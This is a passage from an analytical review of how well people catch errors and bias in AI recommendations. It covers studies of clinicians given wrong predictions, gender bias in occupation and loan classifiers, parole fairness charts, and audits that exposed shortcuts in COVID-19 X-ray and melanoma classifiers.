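| Condition | Right decision | Treated patients without the disease | Did not treat patients with the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Predictions shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Predictions withheld | 55% | 41% | 42% |

The follow-up confirms that wrong predictions do serious harm even when nobody has introduced the errors deliberately. It included no heat maps, so it could not retest them. Because this model erred in both directions, clinicians both overtreated and undertreated patients, whereas the model that always predicted pneumonia mainly caused unnecessary diagnoses.

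Withholding the predictions stopped the overtreatment but not the undertreatment. Clinicians' d′, counting treatment of a patient who has the disease as a hit, fell from about 0.75 without AI to 0.1 with the wrong predictions, and recovered to only 0.4 when the program withheld them. Their criterion for treating was also higher when predictions were withheld than without AI, at about 0 instead of −0.1. They seem to have taken a missing prediction as a hint that the disease was absent, even though each of them had ticked a box confirming that it was not. The diseases for which they did see scores may also have come to mind more easily. Undertreatment rose 13 points among clinicians who had never used such tools and 2 points among those who had, but the experienced group also contained more physicians and older people.

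This was close to a best case for withholding, because the researchers used the patients' true diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. A hospital would need a program that can recognise a doubtful prediction without knowing the diagnosis. A program that relied on the model's confidence would not have caught the biased pneumonia model, which gave high scores to everyone over 80.

### The strength of the clinical evidence

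Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, searched for every study up to November 2025 in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical image models. They found 51, with a median of 10 clinicians each, and rated only 8 as having a low risk of bias. This is partly because they counted every study with fewer than 10 clinicians as high-risk, and they admit that such cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary. Even 8 may be too many, since the 118 participants in the largest of the eight were not medical experts.

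The review also says the field has no randomised controlled trials, but leaves out the 2023 study by Jabbour and colleagues, which randomised almost four times as many people as the review's largest study. Including it would strengthen the review's case that heat maps improve clinicians' opinions of a model more than their decisions. One of the low-risk studies also supports this conclusion. Its 35 neurosurgeons judged brain scans correctly 82.5 per cent of the time alone, 87.7 per cent with a model's prediction and 88.5 per cent when they also saw a heat map, but the gain from adding the heat map was not significant.

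A broader review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found similarly mixed results. Of 13 studies that measured how explanations affected performance, 5 found an improvement, 6 found no effect and 2 found a decline.

Evidence on whether explanations protect clinicians from wrong predictions is even scarcer. Only 6 of the 51 studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed tested this explicitly, for example by including cases that the model got wrong. Two found a benefit, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. By contrast, 25 of the 33 studies that measured whether clinicians understood the explanations reported a positive result. A hospital that asks its doctors whether the heat maps are clear will therefore probably get positive answers but learn little about safety.

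Ud Din and colleagues excluded two experiments from the 51 because people had designed the explanations by hand, but both bear directly on heat maps and wrong advice. In one, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms, and heat maps did not reduce their reliance on incorrect suggestions, with or without added numerical details. In the other, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024), recordings of where physicians looked showed that they paid no more attention to the explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe.

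Of the two studies that found a benefit, one gave clinicians evidence for and against a diagnosis, and the other showed them similar cases instead of a heat map. Both methods require clinicians to compare alternatives before deciding, which may be why they worked, but the studies had only 10 and 16 participants.

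## Occupation and loan decisions in which gender is the cue

Almost everyone knows that gender should not decide who gets a job or a loan, so the word "she" highlighted in a job application is easier to recognize as irrelevant than a collarbone highlighted on an X-ray. If people miss spurious features mainly because they cannot judge them irrelevant, they should do much better when the cue is gender. Two experiments found that people notice when a model uses gender and object to it, but that this hardly helps them find the model's mistakes. They also tend to overlook gender when the model infers it from something else, such as the name of a college.

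### Professors and teachers

Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 600 laypeople to read short biographies and decide whether each described a professor or a teacher. An AI system recommended an answer for each biography, and participants earned five pence for every correct answer. Recruitment software makes similar inferences when it searches the web for candidates, and a professor it misclassifies as a teacher may never hear about a suitable job.

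The biographies came from a collection of 134,436, in which 55 per cent of the professors were men and 60 per cent of the teachers were women. The researchers trained two classifiers on a sample with equal numbers of professors and teachers. One could use only 543 task-relevant words, such as "faculty", "kindergarten" and "phd", and the other only 214 words that predict a person's gender. The gender words include explicit ones, such as pronouns, "husband" and "wife", and proxy features, such as "dance", "art" and "engineering".

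One group of participants saw the first classifier's recommendations, with LIME highlighting the task-relevant words that led to each one. A second group saw the other classifier's recommendations with the gendered words highlighted, and a third saw recommendations without explanations. The researchers chose biographies on which the classifiers agreed, so every group got the same recommendations and only the explanations differed. To keep the explanations faithful, the researchers used simple classifiers that give each word a fixed weight.

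Each participant judged 14 biographies. The AI got six of them wrong, always in line with the gender stereotype, labeling three women professors as teachers and three men teachers as professors. Six of its eight correct answers also fit the stereotype. The researchers included the other two, for a woman professor and a man teacher, so that participants would not conclude that the AI relied only on gender. Both appeared among the first five biographies, because people rely less on an AI when they see too many mistakes early on.

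### More objections, but no better aim

The table gives shares of all answers. The split between the two kinds of override comes from an earlier version of the paper, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl (2023).

| Highlighted words | Accuracy | All overrides | Corrective overrides | Detrimental overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 59.5% | 40.4% | 25.0% | 15.5% |
| Task-relevant | 56.9% | 39.0% | 23.0% | 16.0% |
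| Gendered | 58.0% | 43.5% | 25.7% | 17.8% |

Accuracy did not differ significantly between people who saw gendered words and people who saw task-relevant ones. Those who saw gendered words overrode the AI significantly more often and rated it less fair, at 2.5 out of 5 on average compared with 3.5. The participants who gave the lowest fairness ratings overrode 52 per cent of recommendations, and those who gave the highest overrode 31 per cent. But people who thought the AI unfair rejected more of both its right and its wrong answers.

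These figures also give rough values for d′ and the criterion. The published shares split evenly between right and wrong recommendations, so they seem to cover only the 12 biographies in which the AI followed the stereotype, correctly in six and incorrectly in six. Doubling the share of corrective overrides therefore gives the hit rate, and doubling the share of detrimental overrides gives the false-alarm rate.

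| Highlighted words | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 50.0% | 31.0% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Task-relevant | 46.0% | 32.0% | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Gendered | 51.4% | 35.6% | 0.40 | 0.17 |

These values are approximate because they pool the answers of about 200 people per group, who will have differed in skill and caution. Calculating d′ separately for men's and women's biographies and averaging the two gives 0.51, 0.41 and 0.42, so the order does not depend on pooling the genders. The differences in d′ are small and may be due to chance, but nothing suggests that either kind of explanation made people better at finding errors. The gendered words did lower the criterion, making people more willing to object.

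The gendered words could not have helped much. When the AI labelled a woman "teacher", it highlighted words such as "she" whether she taught at a school or a university. These highlights appeared equally often with right and wrong answers, so participants could infer from them that the model was faulty, but not which answers to reverse. To find the errors, they had to read the biography and judge the occupation for themselves, as people in the baseline group were already doing. The task was also hard, because the researchers had left out biographies that either classifier could label easily.

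### Smaller gaps between men and women

The explanations did not reduce the number of mistakes, but they changed who was misjudged. The next table shows how often people misjudged each group's occupation.

| Highlighted words | Women professors taken for teachers | Men professors taken for teachers | Women teachers taken for professors | Men teachers taken for professors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 41.3% | 21.9% | 39.9% | 58.9% |
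| Task-relevant | 41.1% | 17.0% | 47.1% | 67.0% |
| Gendered | 36.6% | 26.9% | 44.2% | 60.4% |

Without explanations, people overlooked women professors about 19 percentage points more often than men professors. Explanations with gendered words cut that gap to 9.7 points, while explanations with task-relevant words widened it to 24.1. The gap between men and women teachers changed less, from 19.0 points without explanations to 16.2 with gendered words and 19.9 with task-relevant words.

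About half of the improvement for professors came from treating men worse. With gendered words, the share of women professors whom people overlooked fell by 4.7 percentage points, while the share of men professors rose by 5.0 points. The average across the two groups barely changed, from 31.6 per cent at baseline to 31.8 per cent. Neither the fall for women nor the rise for men quite reached statistical significance, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

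Whether this counts as fairer depends on the standard. Schoeffer and colleagues measure fairness by the difference in error rates, and by that measure the gendered words helped. But in an interview with Gallaga for the University of Texas, *When Should Humans Override AI?*, De-Arteaga said that the explanations lead to neither better nor fairer decisions. Her verdict seems more useful for an employer, because a company could narrow the same gap by reversing some of the AI's recommendations for men at random, which would not be good oversight. Still, between two processes with the same number of errors, a company has some reason to prefer the one that spreads them more evenly.

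### Rejecting a right answer that has a bad reason

If the AI correctly labels a woman "teacher" because her biography contains the word "she", and a participant answers "professor" in protest, the study counts this as a detrimental override. One could object that the participant was right to reject the label, because nobody should guess a person's occupation from their gender, even correctly.

The objection is a sound criticism of the model, but it does not justify the opposite answer. In Buijsman and Veluwenkamp's terms, the gendered words undercut "teacher" without rebutting it. The participant should set the recommendation aside and decide from the rest of the biography, which may mention a primary school and so give a good reason to answer "teacher".

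The criterion shows roughly how far people did this. Someone who ignored the AI and was not swayed by the stereotype would override wrong recommendations at the rate she answered correctly, and right recommendations at the rate she answered incorrectly, which gives a criterion of 0. The criterion was 0.25 in the baseline group and 0.17 in the gendered group, so the gendered words moved people about a third of the way towards ignoring the AI.

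Discounting a recommendation that came with a bad reason may have been reasonable, and the accuracy figures cannot show otherwise. The AI was right about only half of the 12 biographies, so following it did not help people judge them correctly. With the baseline group's d′ of 0.50, a person who ignored the AI completely would have been right about 60 per cent of the time instead of 59.5, so discounting its recommendations would have made almost no difference to accuracy.

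In practice, discounting the gendered classifier's recommendations could make people's decisions less accurate. On an ordinary sample of biographies, the classifier had an F1 score of 0.77, a measure that is usually close to accuracy when the two classes are equally common. If it classified three-quarters of biographies correctly and people overrode it at the same rates as in the experiment, they would be right 64 per cent of the time without explanations and 61 per cent with gendered words highlighted, compared with 75 per cent if they followed every recommendation. People would probably do better on easier biographies, but they would have to do a lot better to be more accurate than the AI.

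The score of 0.77 also shows that the words carry information beyond gender. A classifier that used only gender, labelling every man a professor and every woman a teacher, would correctly classify 55 per cent of the professors and 60 per cent of the teachers. The gendered classifier did far better, probably because words such as "dance" and "engineering" also give some information about what a person teaches and where. A participant who dismissed all the highlighted words as sexism would have discarded some legitimate evidence. These words are partly relevant proxies, and a list of them does not show how much of each word's influence comes from gender.

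The same evidence is much easier to use for an approval decision. The task-relevant classifier scored 0.87 without the gendered words, so an employer who can choose between the two has no reason to accept the one that relies on gender. Participants were not asked which system they would buy, and they might have answered well.

Their answer might also have depended on what else they knew. Schoeffer and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people accepted the use of a sensitive attribute after learning that it made a model more accurate or made its error rates more equal. In some real cases, a model that uses gender or race treats a disadvantaged group better than one that does not. Objecting every time "she" is highlighted therefore usually works, but it can harm the people an overseer wants to protect.

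### When the explanation leaves gender out

The participants who saw task-relevant words received the same six stereotyped mistakes as everyone else, but the words "research" and "students" gave them no reason to suspect a pattern. They rated the AI one point fairer than the gendered group did, and they corrected significantly fewer of its mistakes about men teachers than the baseline group did. These findings show that people can take a list of task-relevant words as evidence that a model's results are fair, even though the list doesn't show how its errors are distributed. They don't show that the task-relevant classifier is biased in general, because the researchers selected the mistakes.

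The list may not show the model's real reasons. Schoeffer and colleagues, citing Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), note that an explanation can omit a forbidden feature that the model uses and still win people's trust.

Even if an explanation is accurate and doesn't mention gender, it can also describe a rule that affects only one gender. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) gives a formal test for such cases. An explanation counts as a factor of proxy discrimination if it does not mention the protected attribute but all the real people it applies to share the same value of that attribute. Suppose a bank says it refused a loan because the applicant attended a certain college and asked for more than $10,000. If every past applicant who fits this description is a woman, the explanation is a factor of proxy discrimination.

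The test needs data about real people, which an overseer who sees one explanation does not have. It can also raise false alarms, because a very specific explanation may apply to only two or three people who happen to share a gender. But a bank could run it automatically on thousands of explanations and show the overseer the suspicious ones. Without such help, she has to know which colleges admit only women. The second experiment tested how often people make that connection.

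### Loans, gender and women's colleges

Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked people to predict whether borrowers would repay small loans on time, and analysed the answers of 350 participants. The loans were real and came from the lending website Prosper, but the data did not include gender because US law forbids lenders to consider it. The researchers therefore invented a gender and a college for each borrower. They assigned genders so that 60 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women repaid on time. Most of the colleges had roughly equal numbers of men and women, but a few were women's colleges.

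They then trained one kind of model with the borrower's gender as an input and another with only the college. The first kind was biased directly and the second through a proxy feature. The colleges were all liberal arts colleges with similar rankings, so that participants would have no good reason to prefer one to another.

For each applicant, participants saw the AI's prediction and the applicant's loan amount, loan purpose, occupation, employment status, state, and either gender or college. Those in the explanation groups also saw a bar chart of how strongly each fact pushed the prediction towards "complete" or "late". Everyone judged ten applicants, read some information about bias, and then judged ten more. In each round, the AI predicted that three of the five men and two of the five women would repay on time.

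The information came in two parts:

- The **bias disclosure** told participants that the AI had approved 60 per cent of the men and 40 per cent of the women. It also explained a US rule of thumb that the approval rate of a disadvantaged group should be at least 80 per cent of the other group's.
- The **correlation disclosure** warned that an AI can discriminate against people who went to women's colleges without knowing their gender, and showed a chart of how strongly each college was associated with women or men.

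Everyone read the bias disclosure. Each of the three versions below ran once with explanations and once without, which made six groups of 45 to 69 people.

| What participants saw about each applicant | What they read after the first round |
|---|---|
| Gender | Bias disclosure |
| College | Bias disclosure, and a general warning about proxies that used postcodes and race as its example |
| College | Bias disclosure and correlation disclosure |

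The main measure of fairness was the share of women a participant approved divided by the share of men. A ratio of 1 means equal approval rates, and the AI's ratio was 0.67. Participants also rated how much they agreed that the AI was fair to both genders. The next table shows how explanations and disclosures changed these two measures. A dagger marks statistically significant changes.

| Change | Fairness rating, gender shown | Approval ratio, gender shown | Fairness rating, college shown | Approval ratio, college shown |
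|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding explanations | −0.89† | −0.13† | +0.11 | −0.10† |
| Bias disclosure, without explanations | −0.29 | +0.09 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Both disclosures, without explanations | – | – | −0.42† | +0.06 |
| Bias disclosure, with explanations | −0.01 | +0.09 | −0.43† | +0.10† |
| Both disclosures, with explanations | – | – | −0.66† | +0.16† |

### Seeing the bias and following it anyway

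People rated the AI as much less fair when a bar in its explanation was labelled "gender", but not when the bar was labelled with the name of a college. In both cases, people who saw explanations approved fewer women. Their approval rate for women fell by 13 percentage points when the bar showed gender and by 7 points when it showed a college. Approval of men did not change significantly in either case.

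Participants' comments suggest where detection failed for the colleges. People without explanations sometimes judged a college by whether they had heard of it. People with explanations tended to adopt the model's assessment, and wrote that applicants from women's colleges "didn't go to a good college". They had noticed the bar, which is the second of the four steps, but they took its negative value as information about the college's quality and so did not judge it irrelevant. As a result, they had a reason for the biased prediction that seemed respectable.

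The result for gender is more puzzling, because participants noticed the gender bar in the chart, thought it unfair and still approved fewer women. Goyal and colleagues suggest that explanations help people rationalise a prediction instead of challenging it. The chart also gave participants several other reasons to refuse an applicant. One participant justified a "late" prediction for a woman by noting that the bars other than gender also supported it.

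That participant had found the right method. Suppose the bars for a woman are +0.3 for her occupation, +0.2 for the loan amount, −0.1 for her state and −0.6 for gender. The total is −0.2, so the model predicts "late". Without the gender bar the total is +0.4, and the prediction should be "complete". If the other bars had also added up to a negative number, the prediction should have stayed "late". The chart therefore contained what people needed to correct the model, but they had to do the subtraction themselves. Some did not. One participant had read the bias disclosure and still agreed with a refusal because the negatives seemed to outnumber the positives, although ignoring the gender bar would have reversed that balance.

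A computer could do this subtraction more reliably than a person, and Goyal and colleagues agree that fixing such a model would be better than relying on people to correct it. They point out that fixing the model is not always possible, for instance when a company rents access to a model it cannot change.

The explanations also made people more accurate, by about 4 points when they saw gender and 2 points when they saw the college. At least part of this gain probably came from following the bias, which raises a person's accuracy score in this experiment. The researchers had invented the applicants' genders, so they had to estimate how likely each altered applicant was to repay, and they built the link between gender and repayment into that estimate. Suppose half of all borrowers repay on time, and a man and a woman each have a 50 per cent chance according to everything except gender. The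 estimate becomes 60 per cent for the man and 40 per cent for the woman. Approving him and refusing her then has an expected accuracy of 60 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for approving both.

### What the disclosures added

Telling people that the AI was biased changed little when they had no explanations. Those who also learned which colleges were women's colleges rated the AI as less fair, but their decisions did not become significantly fairer. They could not see which predictions the bias had affected.

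The disclosures worked better with explanations. People who saw a negative bar beside a college and knew that it was a women's college could connect the two. Their approval rate for women rose by 10 points, and the approval ratio rose by 0.16. Even the bias disclosure alone raised the ratio by 0.10 in the college groups, so a general warning about proxies seems to have led some people to look at the colleges more critically. In the gender groups, the approval rate for women rose by 8 points, but the ratio did not improve significantly.

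Much of this benefit only undid the harm from the explanations. People who had both explanations and disclosures did not have a significantly better approval ratio than people who saw only the predictions. The difference was 0.01 for the gender groups and at most 0.03 for the college groups. However, people who had both were much more likely to call the AI unfair, so the combination may be useful to a bank that wants its staff to report a biased model.

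The effect of the disclosures is hard to interpret for two reasons. The bias disclosure stated that decision makers should follow the 80 per cent rule, so some participants may have approved more women because they thought the researchers wanted them to. Everyone also read a disclosure between the two rounds, so there was no group whose decisions could have changed through practice alone. The larger change after the correlation disclosure is better evidence, because both college groups had the same amount of practice.

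A third feature probably hides some of the benefit. Participants answered on a five-point scale, and the researchers counted "neutral" as agreement with the AI. Many of those who recognised the bias against women's colleges chose "neutral" for a woman the AI had rejected. That answer is sensible for someone who no longer trusts the prediction but has no evidence for the opposite one, yet it counts as a refusal in the approval ratio. A bank would also have to turn "neutral" into a decision, but it could ask for more information first.

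Some participants forgot which colleges were women's colleges when they needed to know. Gaube and colleagues say warning signs must be timely and accessible, and a chart seen once before judging ten applicants hardly meets that standard. A label saying "women's college" next to the bar would be easier to use, though Goyal and colleagues did not test one.

Other participants had the information and did not care. One wrote that if the AI was discriminating, "it probably has a good reason to". People who trusted AI in general before the study were less likely to notice the bias when the model used the college, but not when it used gender directly. Even a trusting person can see the word "gender" on the screen, but she has to doubt the model before she suspects the college.

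### Why gender in an explanation had opposite effects

Highlighting gendered words led people to resist the stereotype in the study of professors and teachers, but showing gender led them to follow it in the loan study. In the first study, only gendered words were highlighted, so the explanation gave participants who rejected those words no other reason to accept the AI's answer. The loan chart also showed the applicant's job and the size of the loan, which gave people acceptable reasons to agree with the AI.

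The two studies also used different tasks. A person can judge someone's occupation from a biography, but few laypeople can tell from five facts whether a stranger will repay a loan. Chen and colleagues found that people with a weak intuition often deferred to an AI that showed feature weights, and the loan study fits that pattern. The comparison is only suggestive, because the experiments also measured fairness differently. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that a real model might highlight sensitive words, relevant words or both. The mixed case in the loan study is probably closer to what most overseers will see.

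Biased explanations may also continue to affect people's decisions after they are removed. Goyal and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Wang, Liang and Yin on bids for rental housing, in which explanations led people to make less fair decisions even after the researchers removed the AI's predictions and explanations. If the same happens in a bank, switching off a biased model will not be enough to restore its staff's earlier judgement.

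### Showing the size of the bias with every decision

If people forget a disclosure, an interface could repeat it with every case. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* with 48 people who decided whether to grant parole. The participants saw real criminal histories with randomly assigned names, ages and photographs, and the researchers assigned each history equally often to men and women and to Black and white candidates. Participants decided alone in one condition, saw an AI recommendation in the second, and in the third also saw a chart that supposedly showed how biased the AI was between ethnic groups and which features contributed to the bias. The recommendations were right half of the time. The charts contained random numbers, and half of the charts showed a strong bias while the other half showed a weak one.

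Accuracy was about 60 per cent in every condition. The researchers measured unfairness as the gap in each participant's accuracy between Black and white candidates. This gap averaged 26.6 points when people decided alone, 16.7 with recommendations and 11.1 with both recommendations and the bias charts. The gap between men and women narrowed similarly, and the researchers conclude that the charts made people fairer.

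However, participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with charts, and this difference could explain the whole result. When someone judges four Black and four white candidates, one extra mistake in either group creates a gap of 25 points. The measure ignores the direction of the gap, so chance gaps do not cancel out when the researchers average over participants. If every participant were unbiased and had a 60 per cent chance of being right about each candidate, the expected gap from luck alone would be about 27 points over 8 decisions, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32.

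| Condition | Decisions | Gap between ethnic groups | Gap between men and women | Expected from luck alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 26.6 | 24.5 | 27 |
| With recommendations | 16 | 16.7 | 17.2 | 19 |
| With recommendations and bias charts | 32 | 11.1 | 11.0 | 14 |

The calculation above suggests that the unequal numbers of decisions matter a great deal, although Daish and colleagues concluded from a simulation before the study that they would not. The study therefore provides hardly any evidence that the charts made people fairer, but it does not show that such charts are useless. An experiment with equal numbers of decisions in each condition would settle the question more efficiently than a larger version of the same design.

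### Recruiters and lenders

EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the European Commission, describes an experiment with professionals, who know the law and the work, rather than laypeople. Human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. They were just as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one programmed to be fair. The fair AI did reduce gender bias in their decisions, so in this case changing the model reduced bias that human oversight had not.

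*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared lists of candidates on a real recruitment platform and found that recruiters who searched the CVs by hand produced lists that were fairer to both genders than the AI's. Lists were also fairer when people had deliberated more. These recruiters were choosing candidates rather than looking for bias in someone else's choices, but the results suggest that employers may gain more from having recruiters assess candidates themselves than from asking them to inspect the AI's reasons.

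Evidence on lenders is less encouraging. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) examines a proposal to show lenders a yellow flag when a model is unsure about an applicant, so that they think harder before deciding. It notes the risk that lenders may use this freedom to refuse applicants the model would have approved. According to research it cites, most overrides by lenders are either no better than random or favour groups that already have an advantage. A few lenders can recognise when a model has too little data about an applicant, and their decisions are more accurate and fairer than the model's, but nobody yet knows how to identify these lenders in advance.

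## How researchers exposed shortcuts in COVID-19 X-ray classifiers

In most of the experiments so far, researchers planted or selected a spurious feature and watched whether other people found it. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) looked for spurious features that nobody had planted. Several teams had published classifiers that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with very high accuracy. DeGrave and colleagues trained models in the same way and found that these models relied heavily on "shortcuts", a common name for spurious features that a model uses in place of signs of disease. Nature Machine Intelligence published the study in 2021, according to the researchers' department at the University of Washington (Allen School, 2021).

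### How the training images came together

The developers of the published models had mostly taken their COVID-positive X-rays from one source and their negative ones from another. To copy this setup, DeGrave and colleagues took positive images from a public repository of 408 X-rays, which its creators had gathered from websites and figures in scientific articles. The 112,120 negative images came from a single hospital in the United States. In a dataset built this way, any consistent difference between the sources predicts the label perfectly.

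The researchers built a second collection that they expected to be safer. All of its images came from the Valencia region of Spain, and one research team had published them. But the 96,270 negative images came from one hospital and the 1,596 positive ones from several, and the two groups covered different periods.

### The fall in performance on outside images

DeGrave and colleagues tested each model on new images from the collection it was trained on and on images from the other collection. They measured performance by the AUC, the chance that a model gives a random positive image a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model gets 1.

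| Training images | AUC on new images from the same collection | AUC on the other collection |
|---|---|---|
| Repository and US hospital | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Valencia | 0.995 | 0.70 |

Measured by how far their scores exceeded 0.5, the first model lost about half of its performance and the Valencia model about 60 per cent. This drop suggested that the models relied on shortcuts, but a sound model can also do worse on unfamiliar images, so the researchers tested other explanations. Simpler networks did not transfer better, and neither did models that predicted only COVID-19 instead of 15 conditions at once. Another possible explanation was that images from articles showed clearer signs of disease than the Valencia images, whose labels came from laboratory tests. But the gap remained when the researchers counted a Valencia image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

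The direction of the X-ray beam is one cue that can fail at another hospital. In the Valencia collection, the beam passed from front to back in 58 per cent of the images from the positive source and 5 per cent of those from the negative source. DeGrave and colleagues give figures of 26 and 40 per cent for the other collection. A program that labelled every front-to-back image "COVID-19" would have an AUC of about 0.77 in Valencia and 0.43 on the other collection, which is worse than guessing.

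Testing on images from another hospital will also fail to expose a cue that is linked to the disease in the same way there. If more men than women have COVID-19 in both places, for example, a model that recognises men will keep part of its score. Networks that DeGrave and colleagues trained to recognise a patient's sex or the direction of the X-ray beam reached an AUC of about 0.95 or more on the other collection. In both collections, the patients' position in the image also differed in a similar way between positive and negative sources. The researchers conclude that signs of disease account for only a minority of the models' performance. That may well be right, but they did not measure the share, and the COVID-19 models may not have used a patient's sex just because a network can recognise it.

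Researchers can also check a collection of X-rays for shortcuts before training a diagnostic model on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes models that each respond to one property, such as an image's sharpness. If such a model can separate positive from negative X-rays, the property predicts the label. Sharpness and contrast predicted the label in COVIDx, an early public collection that computer scientists had assembled, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated. This check takes little effort, but it covers only the properties that someone has thought of.

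### From heat maps to a named cue

To find out what their models used, DeGrave and colleagues made heat maps with Expected Gradients, a feature attribution method that compares an X-ray with many reference images. The score of pixel i is

φᵢ(x) = average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ

Here x is the X-ray, f is the model's output, and x′ is a reference image chosen at random from X-rays without COVID-19. The method blends x and x′ in a proportion set by α, a random number between 0 and 1, and measures the output's response at that blend. A pixel gets a high score if it differs from the references and the output responds to that difference.

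The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also often highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, arrows, the edges of the image and the diaphragm. Radiologists do not routinely look at these regions for signs of COVID-19, and the style of the letters differed between the sources of the positive and negative images.

Heat maps do not show which features of a region mattered, so the researchers also trained a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces images while another learns to distinguish them from real ones. This GAN learned to make negative X-rays resemble positive ones and the reverse. It also had to learn to restore the original image, which discouraged needless changes. The GAN made the lungs cloudier when it turned a negative image into a positive one, and cloudiness is a real sign of the disease. But it also often added or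 removed side markers and annotations, and changed the brightness of the borders.

This GAN learned only from the images, so its changes showed which features a classifier could use rather than which ones these classifiers did use. The classifiers reliably assigned the altered images to the new class, so the changes included most of the features they relied on. But this result did not show how much of the effect came from changes to the lungs and how much from changes to the markers.

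### Swapping a marker

DeGrave and colleagues tested whether the markers affected the classifier's output by editing X-rays. They swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative image and changed nothing else. In another test, they moved the shoulders of a negative image to the top corners, where they usually appear in the positive images. The table shows the outputs they published for their example images, converted into probabilities of COVID-19.

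| Edit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Negative image receives the positive image's marker | 1 in a million | 50% |
| Positive image receives the negative image's marker | 99.995% | 98.8% |
| Shoulders of a negative image move to the top corners | 1 in 76,000 | 0.8% |

For comparison, the researchers made 1,000 similar edits with random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's score as much as the new marker did, and only four raised the negative image's score more. The changes in score were therefore due to the marker itself, not just the disturbance any edit causes.

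Researchers suspected a shortcut after testing on outside images, and they used heat maps and generated images to identify the markers as a likely cue. But only the swap confirmed that changing a marker affects the output.

An audit that only counted changed answers would have missed this result. At a cut-off of 50 per cent, none of the three answers in the table changes, although one marker raised a patient's predicted probability from one in a million to almost exactly 50 per cent. Auditors should therefore record the scores as well as the answers.

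*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* cites a review from a year into the pandemic that found no clinically viable models for COVID-19 imaging, and identifies shortcuts as a major reason.

### Dermatologists describe the differences

A marker on an X-ray is easy to name once a map highlights it. Features in skin photographs are harder to name because colour and texture spread across the whole image. The same group therefore relied on generated images in a later audit, *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023). They examined five classifiers, two of them from phone apps, that tell melanoma, the deadliest skin cancer, from harmless lesions that resemble it.

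For each classifier, the researchers trained generators to alter photographs. Each altered image had to look realistic, get a chosen score from the classifier, and stay close enough to the original for the generator to restore it. Unlike the GAN in the COVID-19 study, these generators learned from the classifier's outputs. They produced two versions of each photograph, one that the classifier labelled benign and one it labelled malignant.

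Two dermatologists compared the versions without knowing which was which or which classifier they came from. They said which version looked more like melanoma and described the differences in their own words. After each had judged 100 pairs, the team grouped the descriptions into a list that the dermatologists could then choose from or add to. The audit used 192 photographs and five classifiers, for a total of 960 pairs. Twenty pairs took about half an hour, so the full set would take each dermatologist about 24 hours.

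Darker pigment in the lesion was the most common difference for every classifier. It usually pushed the answer towards "malignant", as it would for a dermatologist. But the dermatologists also noted differences outside the lesion, such as hair, brown spots, skin texture and a pink tint across the image. A pinker image pushed one classifier towards "benign" and another towards "malignant".

The generator produced two versions of a photograph that differed in a way the classifier responded to, but dermatologists were needed to identify the difference and judge whether it mattered. Comparing two versions of one photograph is much easier than working out what a bright patch on a heat map means.

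Their judgements of relevance were not always clear-cut. Brown spots can indicate a history of sun exposure, which raises the risk of melanoma, but no established guideline uses them to diagnose it. The pink tint was easier to judge because it almost certainly came from the lighting or the camera. Daneshjou, one of the two dermatologists, suggested in Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024) that a classifier might associate hair with melanoma because its training set happened to contain many melanomas on hairy skin. This cannot explain every case, because hair in magnified images was typically associated with "benign".

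DeGrave and colleagues then tested the effect of the pink tint by shifting the colour of 20,260 photographs, and the classifiers' scores moved in the directions that the generated pairs had suggested. They could not test most other differences this way because no tool reliably changes, say, the pattern of pigment alone. The dermatologists noted a pink tint most often for one classifier, in 42 per cent of its pairs, but the colour shift affected a different classifier most, so how often people name a cue is a poor guide to its effect.

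The dermatologists could report only differences they could see and describe, so they might have missed cues that have no name. The generators also sometimes changed several features at once. Darker background skin shifted the classifiers' outputs towards "malignant", but it was impossible to tell from the images whether the classifiers were responding to dim lighting or to the patient's skin colour. Either would be a serious fault, but the two would need different fixes.

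*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations (2026)* argues that an auditor learns most from a close image that the classifier assigns to the other class, even if a more realistic one exists. This is a fair point about the classifier, but the dermatologists could not have named a difference that looked like noise.

### Changing one cue at a time

Swapping markers and shifting colours are tests by intervention, like the spurious score of Adebayo and colleagues. An auditor can add, remove, cover or move a cue while holding the rest of the image fixed.

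Removing a cue may not change a model's answers even when adding it does. Suppose a model labels a knee X-ray "arthritis" if it shows either a hospital's tag or a narrow gap between the bones. Removing the tag from X-rays of arthritic knees changes no answers, because the narrow gap is still there, but adding the tag to X-rays of healthy knees changes every answer. The positive X-ray in the marker test may likewise have kept its high score because its other cues were still in place.

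### Hiding the part that doctors need

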